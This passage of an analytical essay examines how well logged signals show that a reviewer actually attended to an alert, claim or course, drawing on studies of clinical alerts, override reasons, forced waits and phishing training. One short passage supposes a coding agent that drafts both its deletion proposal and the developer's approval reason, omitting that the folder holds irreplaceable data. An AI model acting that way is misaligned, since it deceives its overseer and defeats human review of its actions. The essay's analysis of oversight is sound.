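In the first phase, each student placed 60 orders and saw alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of them, depending on their group. Everyone then placed another 20 orders and saw the same ten alerts, half of which signalled a real mistake. The median time spent on each of these alerts was 15.6 seconds in the 10% group, 10.8 in the 50% group and 10.2 in the 80% group. The groups responded correctly to 86.7%, 91.1% and 86.2% of the alerts, respectively, and these differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Across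 all the students, the time spent on an alert did not predict whether the response was correct (p = 0.9).

The first group took about 50% longer than the last group, but their answers were no better. A manager with only the log would have picked them out as the most careful. Baysari and colleagues suggest that students who had seen many alerts learned that they could finish the task without spending time on them. Practice seems at least as plausible an explanation. By the second phase, those students had already seen 48 alerts, compared with only six for the first group, so they may have known where to look.

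Time might fail to predict accuracy because some students take longer to check the patient's allergies against the order, which leads them to the right answer, while others are slow because the alert confuses them, and they answer wrongly. These effects could cancel out when all the students are analyzed together. The experiment cannot confirm this because the researchers didn't monitor what the students read.

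The finding calls for caution because the students were working in a simulation, had limited clinical knowledge and had been told to work as quickly as possible. The p-value of 0.9 means only that the data gave no sign of a link. The test could have missed a modest one, since the percentages imply only about 150 wrong responses out of 1,240.

The experiment is also limited by its range of response times. A student who overrode every alert without reading it would have scored 50%, so students scoring over 86% must mostly have been reading. Even in the fastest group, three quarters of the responses took more than 5.4 seconds, whereas clinicians at Duke closed two thirds of their inpatient alerts in under 3 seconds. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that, among people who take long enough to read an alert, taking longer is little indication that they got it right, but it doesn't test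 two-second dismissals well.

Dwell time also did not show which kinds of mistakes the students made. The odds of a correct response were 4.5 times higher when the right answer was to override than when it was to cancel. If there were equal numbers of each kind, very roughly 95% of responses were correct when the right answer was to override, against 81% when it was to cancel. The students' errors tended to let bad orders through, which is what alerts are meant to prevent.

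What a doctor does after opening an alert may be more informative than how long she looks at it. Opening the patient's record at least shows that she had the facts in front of her, which time spent on the alert does not. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 alerts that primary care doctors had opened from a list. After 34% of them, the doctor went straight to the patient's record. The other alerts stayed on display for a median of 15 seconds, far longer than most of the Duke pop-ups, but the doctor didn't open the record immediately afterward. Some of these alerts needed no action, and doctors went to the record more often when the alert recommended a medication (55%) than when it only gave information (28%).

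### Times too short for reading

Very short times are more useful as evidence. One Duke alert about a missing dosing weight is 36 words long and would take about nine seconds to read at ordinary speed, or perhaps half that to skim. Anyone who closes it in one second has not read it on that occasion. For inpatient alerts that, like this one, prompted clinicians to fill in missing data, the median time on screen was 2.1 seconds.

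The cut-off has to depend on the length of the alert. Another Duke alert reads "Patient's eyes are dilated. Please offer sunglasses", which a clinician could read in under two seconds. If a hospital counted every alert shown for under 3 seconds as unread, it would wrongly fail people who had read the short alerts and still pass many who had not read the long ones.

A person who has seen an alert before can also understand it without rereading it. Elias and colleagues accept that some clinicians may recognise a familiar alert, process it and choose a response within 3 seconds, though they think habit likely explains many of the dismissals under 2 seconds. In Singapore, doctors closed 13% of the catheter alerts in under one second, and some of them may have already known both the message and the patient. This explanation depends on the person already having the information the decision needs,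 so it is weaker when each item is new.

In the United States, many states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Internal Cigna documents obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum show that the insurer's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer had flagged mismatches between the diagnosis and the test or treatment. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

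Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, and said the reviews took place after patients had received care. It declined to give details.

The 1.2 seconds is an average over batches, not strictly a dwell time, because reviewers may not have seen each claim on a screen. But one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 2,000 hours, or fifty 40-hour weeks, at one minute each. The doctor did not have time to understand the individual cases, even if they understood the matching rules.

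Longer times are harder to interpret. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used to mark suspected militants in Gaza for attack. In an excerpt published by Longreads (2024), a source said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing. Common Dreams quotes the same source, identified only as B., as saying that they checked only whether the target was a man, which they could tell from a voice. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

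Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were anonymous and that it could not verify their accounts. It also reported, from the same sources, that intelligence officers knew the system was only 90% accurate in identifying militants. The Conversation quotes the Israeli military's response that analysts must independently examine whether targets meet the definitions in international law.

If B.'s account is right, 20 seconds was long enough for a real check, but that check could not establish whether the man was a militant. A log would show 20 seconds of review whether or not the check could establish this. We know how the time was used only because B. described it. A reviewer at Cigna who spent 20 seconds on a claim might similarly have used them to check the spelling of the name.

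### Making people wait

A designer may want to prevent short times by locking the button until enough time has passed, as some online courses do by requiring a minimum number of minutes. A forced wait might make people check more, but it also removes the short times that could reveal who didn't check.

There is reasonable evidence that short waits help. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) studied five emergency departments where doctors had to wait 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity. Orders for the wrong patient fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 according to NEJM Journal Watch, and were still about 25% lower two years later. The study cannot separate the effect of the delay from that of the request to confirm the patient's identity, which may account for much of the drop. The interruptions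 also took an hour and a half of doctors' time for each error prevented.

Even here, viewing time was a poor guide to who had noticed a problem. Doctors who reported that they had the wrong patient looked at the screen for 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for everyone else. The standard deviation across all viewings was 4.0 seconds, so the two groups' viewing times must have overlapped almost completely.

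In *Now Check Your Input*, Gould, Cox and colleagues (2016) tested waits of different lengths. Thirty-three students in a laboratory copied six-digit numbers into a form, then could check each one before confirming it. In 16 of the 240 trials, the software secretly swapped two digits to see whether the students would catch the mistake. Students corrected 34% of these planted errors with no wait, 62% with a 3-second wait and 65% with a 6-second wait, so nearly all the benefit came from the first three seconds.

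The students had little else to do in their cubicles, so the researchers repeated the test online with 202 paid workers, who faced waits of zero to ten seconds. Longer waits still reduced missed errors, but the wait's length explained only about 3% of the variation, compared with 13% in the laboratory. Ninety-one of the 195 workers analysed switched to another window during a wait, 880 times in all, and they switched more often when the waits were longer. The software could not detect anyone who picked up a phone. Most workers nevertheless agreed when asked that they had used the wait to check their input.

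Gould and colleagues compare this with a device that British railways adopted after a fatal crash at Welwyn Garden City in 1935. Before making a dangerous change to the signals, a signalman had to wind a handle for a couple of minutes. This gave him time to think about what he was doing, though he could also have spent it chatting to a colleague.

A wait may help more if it comes when the person has something to examine and is inclined to skip it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answered questions with an AI system's advice and rated their trust in it as they went. When the rating rose above 8 out of 10, the software showed the recommendation and then made them wait ten seconds before deciding. The wait reduced over-reliance and made their final decisions more accurate. When trust was low, a ten-second "AI is thinking" message before the recommendation did not reduce under-reliance.

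So forced waits can cause some checking, but they make dwell time a worse measure of whether someone read the item. Suppose half of a group of reviewers read an item that takes five seconds to read. Without a forced wait, 95% of those who read it stay for at least five seconds, as do 30% of those who don't read it, because they are typing or talking to someone. Staying five seconds has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 as a sign of reading. Leaving sooner has a ratio of about 0.07, which lowers the chance that a reviewer read the item from 50% to 7%. If the button stays locked for five seconds, everyone stays, the ratio is 1, and the log no longer shows the early departures that were evidence of not reading. An employer who left the button unlocked but reprimanded people for short times would soon lose much of this evidence too, since leaving a window open takes no effort.

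The time after the button unlocks is still informative in principle, but it is hard to interpret. Gould and colleagues treated a long delay then as a hint that the worker had wandered off, so a longer time would suggest less attention. An immediate click could come from someone who had finished reading and was waiting to continue, or from someone who had watched only the button. Designers could recover some of the information lost to the lock by recording when people first try to press the button, though users might change their behavior once they found out.

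## Giving a reason: menus, free text and hard stops

A required reason ought to be better evidence than a click or the time spent viewing an alert, because other people can check it. Suppose a doctor overrides an alert about two interacting drugs and writes that the patient's kidneys were working normally last week and that she will test them again in a fortnight. A colleague can look up last week's result and later see whether she ordered the new test. Somebody who had not read the alert, or did not know the patient, would struggle to write a reason that passed both checks.

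Few systems require this much. Usually the doctor picks a reason from a short menu, sometimes with a box for free text. Typing keeps the alert open longer, as it did at Duke, but a reviewer could learn far more from the words than from the extra seconds.

### Promises to monitor

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked prescribers' reasons for overriding drug-interaction alerts against patients' records at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. When the software warned of an interaction likely to cause serious injury, the prescriber could cancel the order or override the alert by choosing a reason from a menu. The prescriber could promise to monitor the patient or change the dose as the alert advised, say that the patient had taken both drugs before without trouble, say that no other drug would do, or choose "other".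 The researchers examined 496 overrides, eight from each of 62 prescribers.

"Will monitor as recommended" was the most common reason. The researchers considered 121 of the overrides with this reason appropriate, but the recommended test had been ordered in time in only 43 of them (35.5%). The time limits were fairly generous, at three weeks for a clotting test and 12 weeks for a test of muscle damage. Prescribers who promised to adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases.

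The 62 prescribers overrode alerts most often, so their colleagues may have kept their promises more often. Seniority also mattered. Records supported the reasons staff physicians gave in about 47% of their appropriate overrides, compared with about 75% for other prescribers. The staff physicians probably didn't know less about drug interactions. They may have been busier, or more confident that nothing would go wrong. A broken promise is therefore only weak evidence that the prescriber didn't understand the risk when she made it.

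The promise is weak evidence of understanding too, partly because of its wording. A prescriber can agree to monitor "as recommended" without knowing what the alert recommended. If she had to enter which test she would order, and when, the box would be harder to fill in without reading the alert.

### Empty reasons and sound decisions

Free text does not help if the software accepts any text. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two hospitals in Riyadh where doctors overrode 4.2 million alerts in two and a half years. Doctors entered free text for 13,461 of these, and 68% of the entries were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". About one override in a thousand therefore had a meaningful comment.

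The menu was not much more informative. Doctors chose "No Overridden Reason Selected" for 37.7% of the overrides and "Physician Approved Override" for another 43.4%. The second option only restates that the doctor overrode the alert. The number of alerts probably explains much of this. Inpatient doctors received 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered. Writing a real reason for every override, at ten seconds each, would have taken doctors nearly 12,000 hours.

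A prescriber who gives no reason can still have made a sound decision. In the Harvard practices, prescribers chose "other" and left the box blank 80 times, but Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the patient's notes in 70 of those cases. Often the patient had taken both drugs before. Reviewers judged 68% of the 496 overrides at Harvard appropriate, and 79% of a sample of 307 in Riyadh.

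Neither percentage is a good estimate for all overrides. The Riyadh sample included similar numbers of most types of alert, although warnings about duplicate drugs made up 80% of the total. The reviewers approved of 86% of the overrides of duplicate warnings but only 43% of those of warnings about newly recorded drug allergies, where a mistake can be far more dangerous.

The Harvard figure looks generous. Slight and colleagues' first screening sent overrides marked "other", "already tolerated" or "no reasonable alternatives" on to chart review, and their counts imply that nearly all of these passed as appropriate, even where the box was blank. Of the 302 overrides with a simple promise to monitor or adjust the dose, only 156 passed. The higher pass rate for blank boxes is probably a result of how the screening worked, not of better decisions.

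This problem extends beyond one study. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%. They report that researchers generally counted an override as appropriate if the doctor's stated reason was acceptable and agreed with the guidelines and the chart. When the reason helps decide whether an override was appropriate, that judgement cannot independently test how informative reasons are.

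### Reading understanding into a menu

Researchers sometimes treat a plausible reason as a sign that the doctor understood the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It appeared when a primary care doctor opened the patient's chart, and the doctor had to accept it, defer it to the next visit or give a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode 742 of the 1,243 alerts. Their most common reasons were that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Samal and colleagues took these reasons to suggest that the doctors had read and understood the recommendation, and had good clinical reasons to wait.

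They may be right, but a doctor could sensibly choose any of those reasons for almost any patient with high blood pressure, without reading past the alert's first line. The alert also appeared before the visit had properly begun, when many doctors would have wanted to dismiss it. Doctors deferred the alert another 182 times, which they could do without giving a reason. Samal and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been a workaround.

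Some of the free-text comments are much better evidence, though one was only "x". One doctor wrote "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the patient had reacted to the recommended type of drug with dangerous swelling. Another wrote "Does not have CKD", which disputes the diagnosis that triggered the alert. A reviewer can check both statements against the chart, and neither would make sense for most of the other patients.

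The alert did improve treatment. Patients whose doctors saw it received care in line with the recommendation 49.9% of the time, compared with 34.6% for other patients. That is a good reason to keep it, but a hospital can't tell from these figures which of the doctors who chose "will review chart" had understood the alert.

### Blocking the order

Some alerts require more than a reason. A hard stop blocks the user until they meet a demanding condition, such as phoning a pharmacist. Two randomized trials at the same Pennsylvania hospitals show how differently asking for a reason and imposing a hard stop can work. Both concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, especially when taken with certain other drugs.

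The first, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), tested an alert meant to stop clinicians from prescribing warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Half of the 1,963 clinicians received an ordinary alert that needed no response. The others received one that required them to pause and enter a "reason for override", according to the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required a reason and 28% of the ordinary ones, although the researchers had expected the requirement to reduce risky prescribing. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

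The second trial tested a near hard stop on combining warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe an alert stating that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To go ahead, a clinician had to phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians in the control group saw no alert. Instead, a pharmacist phoned them about the risk, which was already standard practice.

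After 57% of the 194 alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, the same was true of 13.5% of the 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared. The alert worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective, although the groups still differed when the trial ended.

The ethics board stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed or prevented treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. Penn Medicine said none of the four was harmed. Six months before stopping the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. Strom and Schinnar thought it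 unclear whether the alert had prevented enough harm to justify the delays, because nobody had yet reviewed what happened to the patients who received both drugs.

A near hard stop can change what people do whether or not they understand why. A clinician who dropped the order might have recognised the risk of bleeding, or might have had no time to phone the pharmacy. The trial counted a response as successful if the clinician left the drug unordered for ten minutes, so its successes could include clinicians who gave up on a drug the patient needed.

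A hard stop makes more sense where going ahead is rarely justified and waiting does little harm. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that required doctors to phone the laboratory before repeating any of more than 1,200 tests. Doctors phoned to override only 3% of the alerts, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the value of the doctors' time. Horng's team also reduced duplicates without blocking anyone, by putting a red border around tests already ordered during the visit. Unintentional duplicate laboratory orders fell by 49%.

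Alerts can be useful without requiring a response. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. The 58 included all four studies of alerts that required no response. The evidence is weaker than that total suggests because most of the studies fell short on the reviewers' quality criteria, and only eight of the 13 randomized trials found an improvement.

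### When having to justify a decision helps

People might also think harder if they know they will have to explain themselves. Psychologists call this accountability, and its effects depend heavily on when people learn about it and whom they expect to answer to.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including capital punishment and affirmative action. They told some participants that their answers were confidential, and others that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant, whose views they described as liberal or conservative or left unstated. Some people wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and others did so afterwards. Raters scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, giving higher scores to people who recognised several sides of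 an issue and connected them.

| Whom participants expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability clearly deepened people's thinking only when they had not yet taken a position and did not know the views of the person they had to answer to. Participants who knew those views before taking a position tended to move towards them. Those who had already taken a position justified it, and their thinking became simpler than that of people who answered to nobody. The differences are small for a seven-point scale, and complex thinking is not necessarily correct, but the pattern suggests that override boxes may do little to deepen doctors' thinking. A doctor has usually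 chosen the drug by the time an alert appears, and if the box comes with a menu, she can also see which answers the hospital will accept.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the wider research to ask when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Beck (2017) that, in his group's work, "only quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" had made people more self-critical.

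One clinical trial does suggest that a required justification can help. Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested an alert that appeared when a doctor prescribed antibiotics for a respiratory infection that probably did not need them. It prompted the doctor for a written justification and warned that the justification would go into the patient's medical record. MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that the antibiotic prescribing rate fell from 23.2% to 5.2% among doctors who received the alert, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group. The alert therefore seems to account for only about seven percentage points of the 18-point fall among doctors who received it.

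Two features may explain why this worked when the compulsory reason for warfarin did not. Colleagues could read the justification later. Doctors also see many patients with coughs and colds, so after a few alerts they would have known about the box before deciding what to prescribe. In Tetlock's experiment, accountability helped when people knew about it in advance. But the trial can't show that doctors thought harder. Some may have preferred not to write an embarrassing sentence in the chart, and patients would have benefited either way.

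An organisation could make reasons more informative by auditing whether people do what they promise. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn intelligence agencies that judging people on their procedures can turn the procedures into "bureaucratic rituals", as seems to have happened to the free-text box in Riyadh. They also warn that judging people on results encourages them to manipulate the results. Managers at the food company Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, changed the timing of shipments to make sure they did. If a hospital audited every promise to monitor, its doctors might choose "other" more often, because that option doesn't commit them to anything.

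### Reasons written by a machine

The doctors in these studies gave their reasons between 2006 and 2022, when writing a relevant sentence about a patient usually required knowing something about that patient. A language model with access to the chart can now write that sentence. It can include the earlier reaction to the drug, the latest potassium result and a plan for another test in two weeks, and the doctor only has to press "accept".

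Suppose that, without a drafting tool, 80% of the reviewers who understand a case write a specific and accurate reason, and 10% of those who don't understand it do so by luck or by copying. The likelihood ratio is 8, so a good reason raises a 50% chance of understanding to 89%. If a drafting tool raises those shares to 95% and 90%, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and the same reason raises the chance to only 51%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the written record could improve while becoming almost useless as evidence about the reviewer. The tool would also eliminate entries like "Gjgfh", which are an easily spotted warning that reviewers aren't taking the requirement seriously.

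A reason drafted for the reviewer can still be useful. If it is accurate, a later reader can use it to see why the decision might have been sound, and it may point the reviewer to a fact she had missed. It can also be checked against the case as easily as a reason she wrote herself. The check can show that the reason is correct, but that is no longer much evidence that she knew it.

Her changes to the draft are better evidence. A reviewer who deletes a false statement about the patient's allergies shows that she read the draft and knew enough to correct it. Accepting a draft unchanged is much weaker evidence, because it is the right response to a good draft but also the easiest one to a bad draft. Software could record whether she typed or pasted the text, but she could retype a model's answer in a minute or so. It would be more reliable to question her about the reason later without AI help,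 as Bodkin and colleagues propose for researchers.

Drafting tools raise a further problem when the AI system that made a proposal also drafts the overseer's reason for approving it. Suppose a coding agent wants to delete a folder and describes the command as "removes old build files". If it also drafts the developer's justification, it will probably write that the folder contains only old build files, and the developer can accept that with one click. An auditor reading the log would see that the proposal and the reason agree, but only because the same agent wrote both. If the folder also holds the only copy of last month's results, both could leave that out.

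## Compliance courses and comprehension quizzes

A quiz is much easier to mark than a typed reason, because whoever writes the questions already knows the answers, while someone has to look into the case to find out whether a reason is true. Employers put quizzes at the end of compulsory online courses on safety, harassment and computer security. Medical researchers use them to check that volunteers understand a trial before joining it.

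### The parts of a course

In a typical online course, the "next" button on each slide stays locked until the narration finishes or a countdown ends. A timer checks that the learner has spent the minimum required time, called seat time, on the course. The learner then takes a quiz and, after passing, receives a certificate, which the employer files as a completion record.

The timer measures how long the course was open. According to HSI's *OSHA 10 and 30 Hour Training*, a page for students on workplace safety courses in the United States, the clock keeps running if a student leaves the browser open in the background, but the session ends after 15 minutes of inactivity. If any mouse movement counts as activity, a student could keep the clock running by nudging the mouse every 14 minutes, or about 43 times in a ten-hour course. Students who finish early have to go back over earlier topics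 until they reach the minimum, so the rule most burdens those who already know the subject. Everyone with a certificate has put in the hours, so the hours, like a compulsory click, have a likelihood ratio of 1.

Some courses also check who is taking them. NMLS, the US licensing system for mortgage professionals, has students declare that they completed the entire seat time and did not share their login. Empire Learning's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a check in which students draw a password on the screen. After three failed attempts, the system emails them a code for choosing a new password, so the check is only about as secure as the student's email account.

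### A law that counts hours

The California Government Code requires employers with five or more employees to give supervisors at least two hours of sexual harassment training every two years, and all other employees at least one hour. In early 2018, when the requirement covered only supervisors at larger employers, the California Code of Regulations defined two hours of e-learning as a program that takes the supervisor "no less than two hours to complete". An employment lawyer promoted to manager would have to spend at least two hours on it, the same minimum as for someone who had never heard of the law.

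The rule is easy to defend as a rule about courses, because it stops vendors from selling a five-minute slideshow as training and an inspector can check it. Besides the time requirement, the regulation required courses to include questions that assess learning, activities that test whether supervisors can apply what they learned, and numerous hypothetical scenarios. But it set no pass mark, and the records employers had to keep did not include anyone's answers.

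Current guidance has much the same list. The California Civil Rights Department's *Sexual Harassment Prevention Training* (2022) tells employers to keep, for at least two years, the names of those trained, the date, the type of training, the materials, the provider's name and any certificates. The department asks employers not to send in these documents, and it does not track who completes its own free online courses.

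A newer state law requires more detail. *California Senate Bill 513*, a summary by the law firm Stokes Wagner, explains that since January 2026 the training records employees can ask to see must include the training's length and date, its core competencies and any resulting certification. The bill's text, as published by CalMatters, refers to the core competencies "of a training", so an employer can fill in that field from the course brochure without finding out what the employee can do.

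### What people did after the training

In computer security, employers have a rare chance to compare course completion records with later behavior. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. An employer can send its staff a harmless imitation and see who clicks.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight monthly rounds of these emails at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, in 2023. The 19,789 employees also had to complete a yearly online security course with videos and quizzes. Earlier research had found that scores on security quizzes rise after training and fall back within months. If the yearly course had the same effect, employees who had just taken it should have clicked less often than those who had taken it long ago.

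People who had taken the course more recently were not less likely to click. Each extra 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of clicking by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), so if anything, people clicked slightly less as time passed. A recent completion date was therefore useless for predicting who would click. The result is weaker evidence that the course taught nothing, because the researchers had no untrained group for comparison under hospital policy, and they would have seen the same pattern if people had remembered the lesson for years.

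The second part of the study did have a control group. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950. Anyone in the control group who clicked on a fake email saw an error page. In the other groups, people who clicked saw a training page, which either listed tips or took them through interactive questions. Some groups got general material, and others got material about the email that had just fooled them.

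Averaged over all the emails, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more, since 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about a suspended Outlook account and 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy.

More than three quarters of the training sessions lasted less than a minute. Depending on the version of the training, between 37% and 51% lasted zero seconds, though script-blocking software may account for some of these. People completed the training in only 24% of sessions, by pressing an "acknowledge" button at the end.

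That button is a small proof-of-attention requirement, and whether pressing it predicted fewer clicks on later emails depended on what people had to do first. On the interactive pages, they had to answer every question. Those who had completed at least one interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had opened the same kind of page and left. On the pages of tips, people only had to scroll down before pressing the button, and doing so predicted no improvement. Each additional page of tips someone completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking on a later email. Total time spent on training pages did not predict fewer clicks either.

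Perhaps the interactive pages taught people something, or perhaps more careful people were more likely to finish them. Ho and colleagues cautiously favour the first explanation, because if finishing were only a sign of care, those who finished the pages of tips should have done better too. But answering every question takes more persistence than scrolling, so the people who finished the interactive pages may have differed from those who finished the tips. The distinction matters less to an employer who wants to know whom to trust, because a session that picks out careful people is still a signal even if it teaches them nothing, although a 19% difference in odds makes it a weak one.

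Engagement with training can even be associated with worse results. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 19,341 employees of a large research university over 17 rounds of fake phishing emails. Among people who clicked, those who engaged with the education page were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. The researchers suspect that exploring a fake attack without consequences made people bolder.

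These logs are also easy to misread. About 20% of people who clicked on one email clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. Most of the repeat clicking reflected lasting differences between employees. After allowing for those differences and for employees' earlier behavior, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click and the training that followed it raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

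### Studies that found larger effects

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) was the largest study of this kind before the San Diego trial, and its results were discouraging. Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Half were eligible to see a voluntary training page after clicking on a fake email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more fake emails, compared with 647 in the half without training.

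Voluntary training may fail because people skip it. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) studied training that people could not skip, among more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies. New staff had to answer eight of ten multiple-choice questions correctly before they could use internal systems. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate on the fake emails fell from 8.5% in January 2024 to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

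That is a much bigger fall than in San Diego, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. The emails changed from month to month, and failure rates for individual templates ranged from zero to 36%, so a harder set in January could explain much of the fall.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of people who fell for one email never did so again, and they credit the immediate feedback. But the figure could be that high even if nobody learned anything. Overall, 5.1% of the emails succeeded. If every employee received ten emails in a year and had a constant 5.1% chance of falling for each one, about 59% would never fail, 32% would fail exactly once and 9% would fail more than once. So 78% of those who failed at all would fail only once.

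During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of those who fell for the emails, so they failed at roughly three times their colleagues' rate or more. They had just had to pass the quiz. They may have failed because they didn't yet know what an ordinary company email looked like, which a general quiz would not cover.

Training companies report even larger improvements. ITPro's *Employee phishing training is working* cites figures from KnowBe4, which supplied San Diego's annual course. In those figures, the share of employees likely to fall for an attack dropped from around a third to 19% after three months of training. KnowBe4 has an obvious interest in showing that training works, and this drop over time has the same weakness as the one in the European study.

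Lain and colleagues returned to the question in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024). As Ho and colleagues summarise it, training produced a small improvement this time, but people who received only an email warning of consequences for future failures did just as well. Making the training mandatory did not make it more effective. On this evidence, much of the benefit comes from reminding people that phishing exists, which takes a few seconds and doesn't require a quiz.

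Training seems to raise test scores. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) pooled 69 studies in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* and found that training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar measures by 1.02 standard deviations, a large effect. The estimate for behavior was 0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be zero. An employer who judged a course by its quiz would probably overestimate how much it had changed people's behavior.

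### Guessing and trying again

A person who passes a quiz might know the subject or might have guessed, but guessing alone is less of a problem than people tend to assume. On a quiz with five questions, four options for each, and a pass mark of four, someone who picks at random has a one in four chance on each question. The chance of getting exactly four right is 5 × (1/4)⁴ × (3/4), or 15/1,024, and the chance of getting all five right is 1/1,024. The total is 16/1,024, so a pure guesser passes one time in 64.

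If 90% of people who understood the material passed, the likelihood ratio of a pass would be 0.9 × 64, or about 58. Few other proof-of-attention signals have a ratio close to that.

Retakes make a quiz easier to pass by guessing. Empire Learning lets students retake any quiz as often as they need and shows them feedback on the questions they missed. HSI allows three attempts at a 70% pass mark. How much a retake helps a guesser depends on the feedback between attempts. If the software shows only which answers were wrong, the guesser can keep the right ones and try a new option for the others. On a question with four options, the chance of having found the right answer then rises to 50% by the second attempt, 75% by the third and 100% by the fourth. If the software shows the correct answers, the guesser can copy them on the next attempt.

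| Attempts allowed | Guesser passes: no feedback | Guesser passes: told which answers were wrong | Guesser passes: shown the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 3% | 19% | 100% |
| 3 | 5% | 63% | 100% |
| 4 | 6% | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that the questions are the same on each attempt and that the guesser remembers the feedback. If the quiz allows unlimited retries and shows the answers, everyone who persists will pass, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1. Drawing fresh questions from a large bank would prevent most of this. An easier remedy is to record the score from the first attempt, before the learner has seen any answers. An employer could still let people retry until they pass, to teach them the material, and use the first score as the evidence.

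Even on a first attempt, people who don't understand the material rarely answer at random. Compliance quizzes often include options that nobody would choose, such as giving a password to a stranger on the phone. Someone who can rule out two of the four options on every question has an even chance on each, and passes 19% of the time. Someone who recognises phrases from the slides and gets each question right 80% of the time passes 74% of the time. Someone who understands the material and gets each question right 95% of the time passes 98% of the time, which is only about 1.3 times as often as the person who recognises phrases. The percentages for each question are made up, but they show that the same quiz can have a likelihood ratio of 58 or 1.3, depending on how well people can answer without understanding.

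### Recognising words and applying them

How well someone can score by recognizing course material depends largely on how the questions are worded. If a slide tells staff to check the sender's address before opening an attachment, a question that asks what to check tests whether they remember the sentence. A better question would show them an invoice from a familiar supplier, with one letter of the sender's address changed, and ask what they would do. To answer it, they have to notice the address without a prompt and see that the rule applies.

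In a course that trains people to oversee a coding agent, a quiz might ask which kinds of command need approval, and a learner could answer by recalling a list from the slides. If the quiz instead showed her an unfamiliar deletion command and asked which files would survive, she would need to work out what the command does. This would still test her general ability, which she may or may not use on a real command next month.

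Questions like these take longer to write, and they become less useful once the answers circulate. People can also fail them for irrelevant reasons, as Messick warned, if the scenario takes a lot of reading or depends on details of somebody else's job. But they come closer to testing understanding as the first section defined it, because the learner has to predict an effect or spot something wrong.

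### Answers that come too quickly

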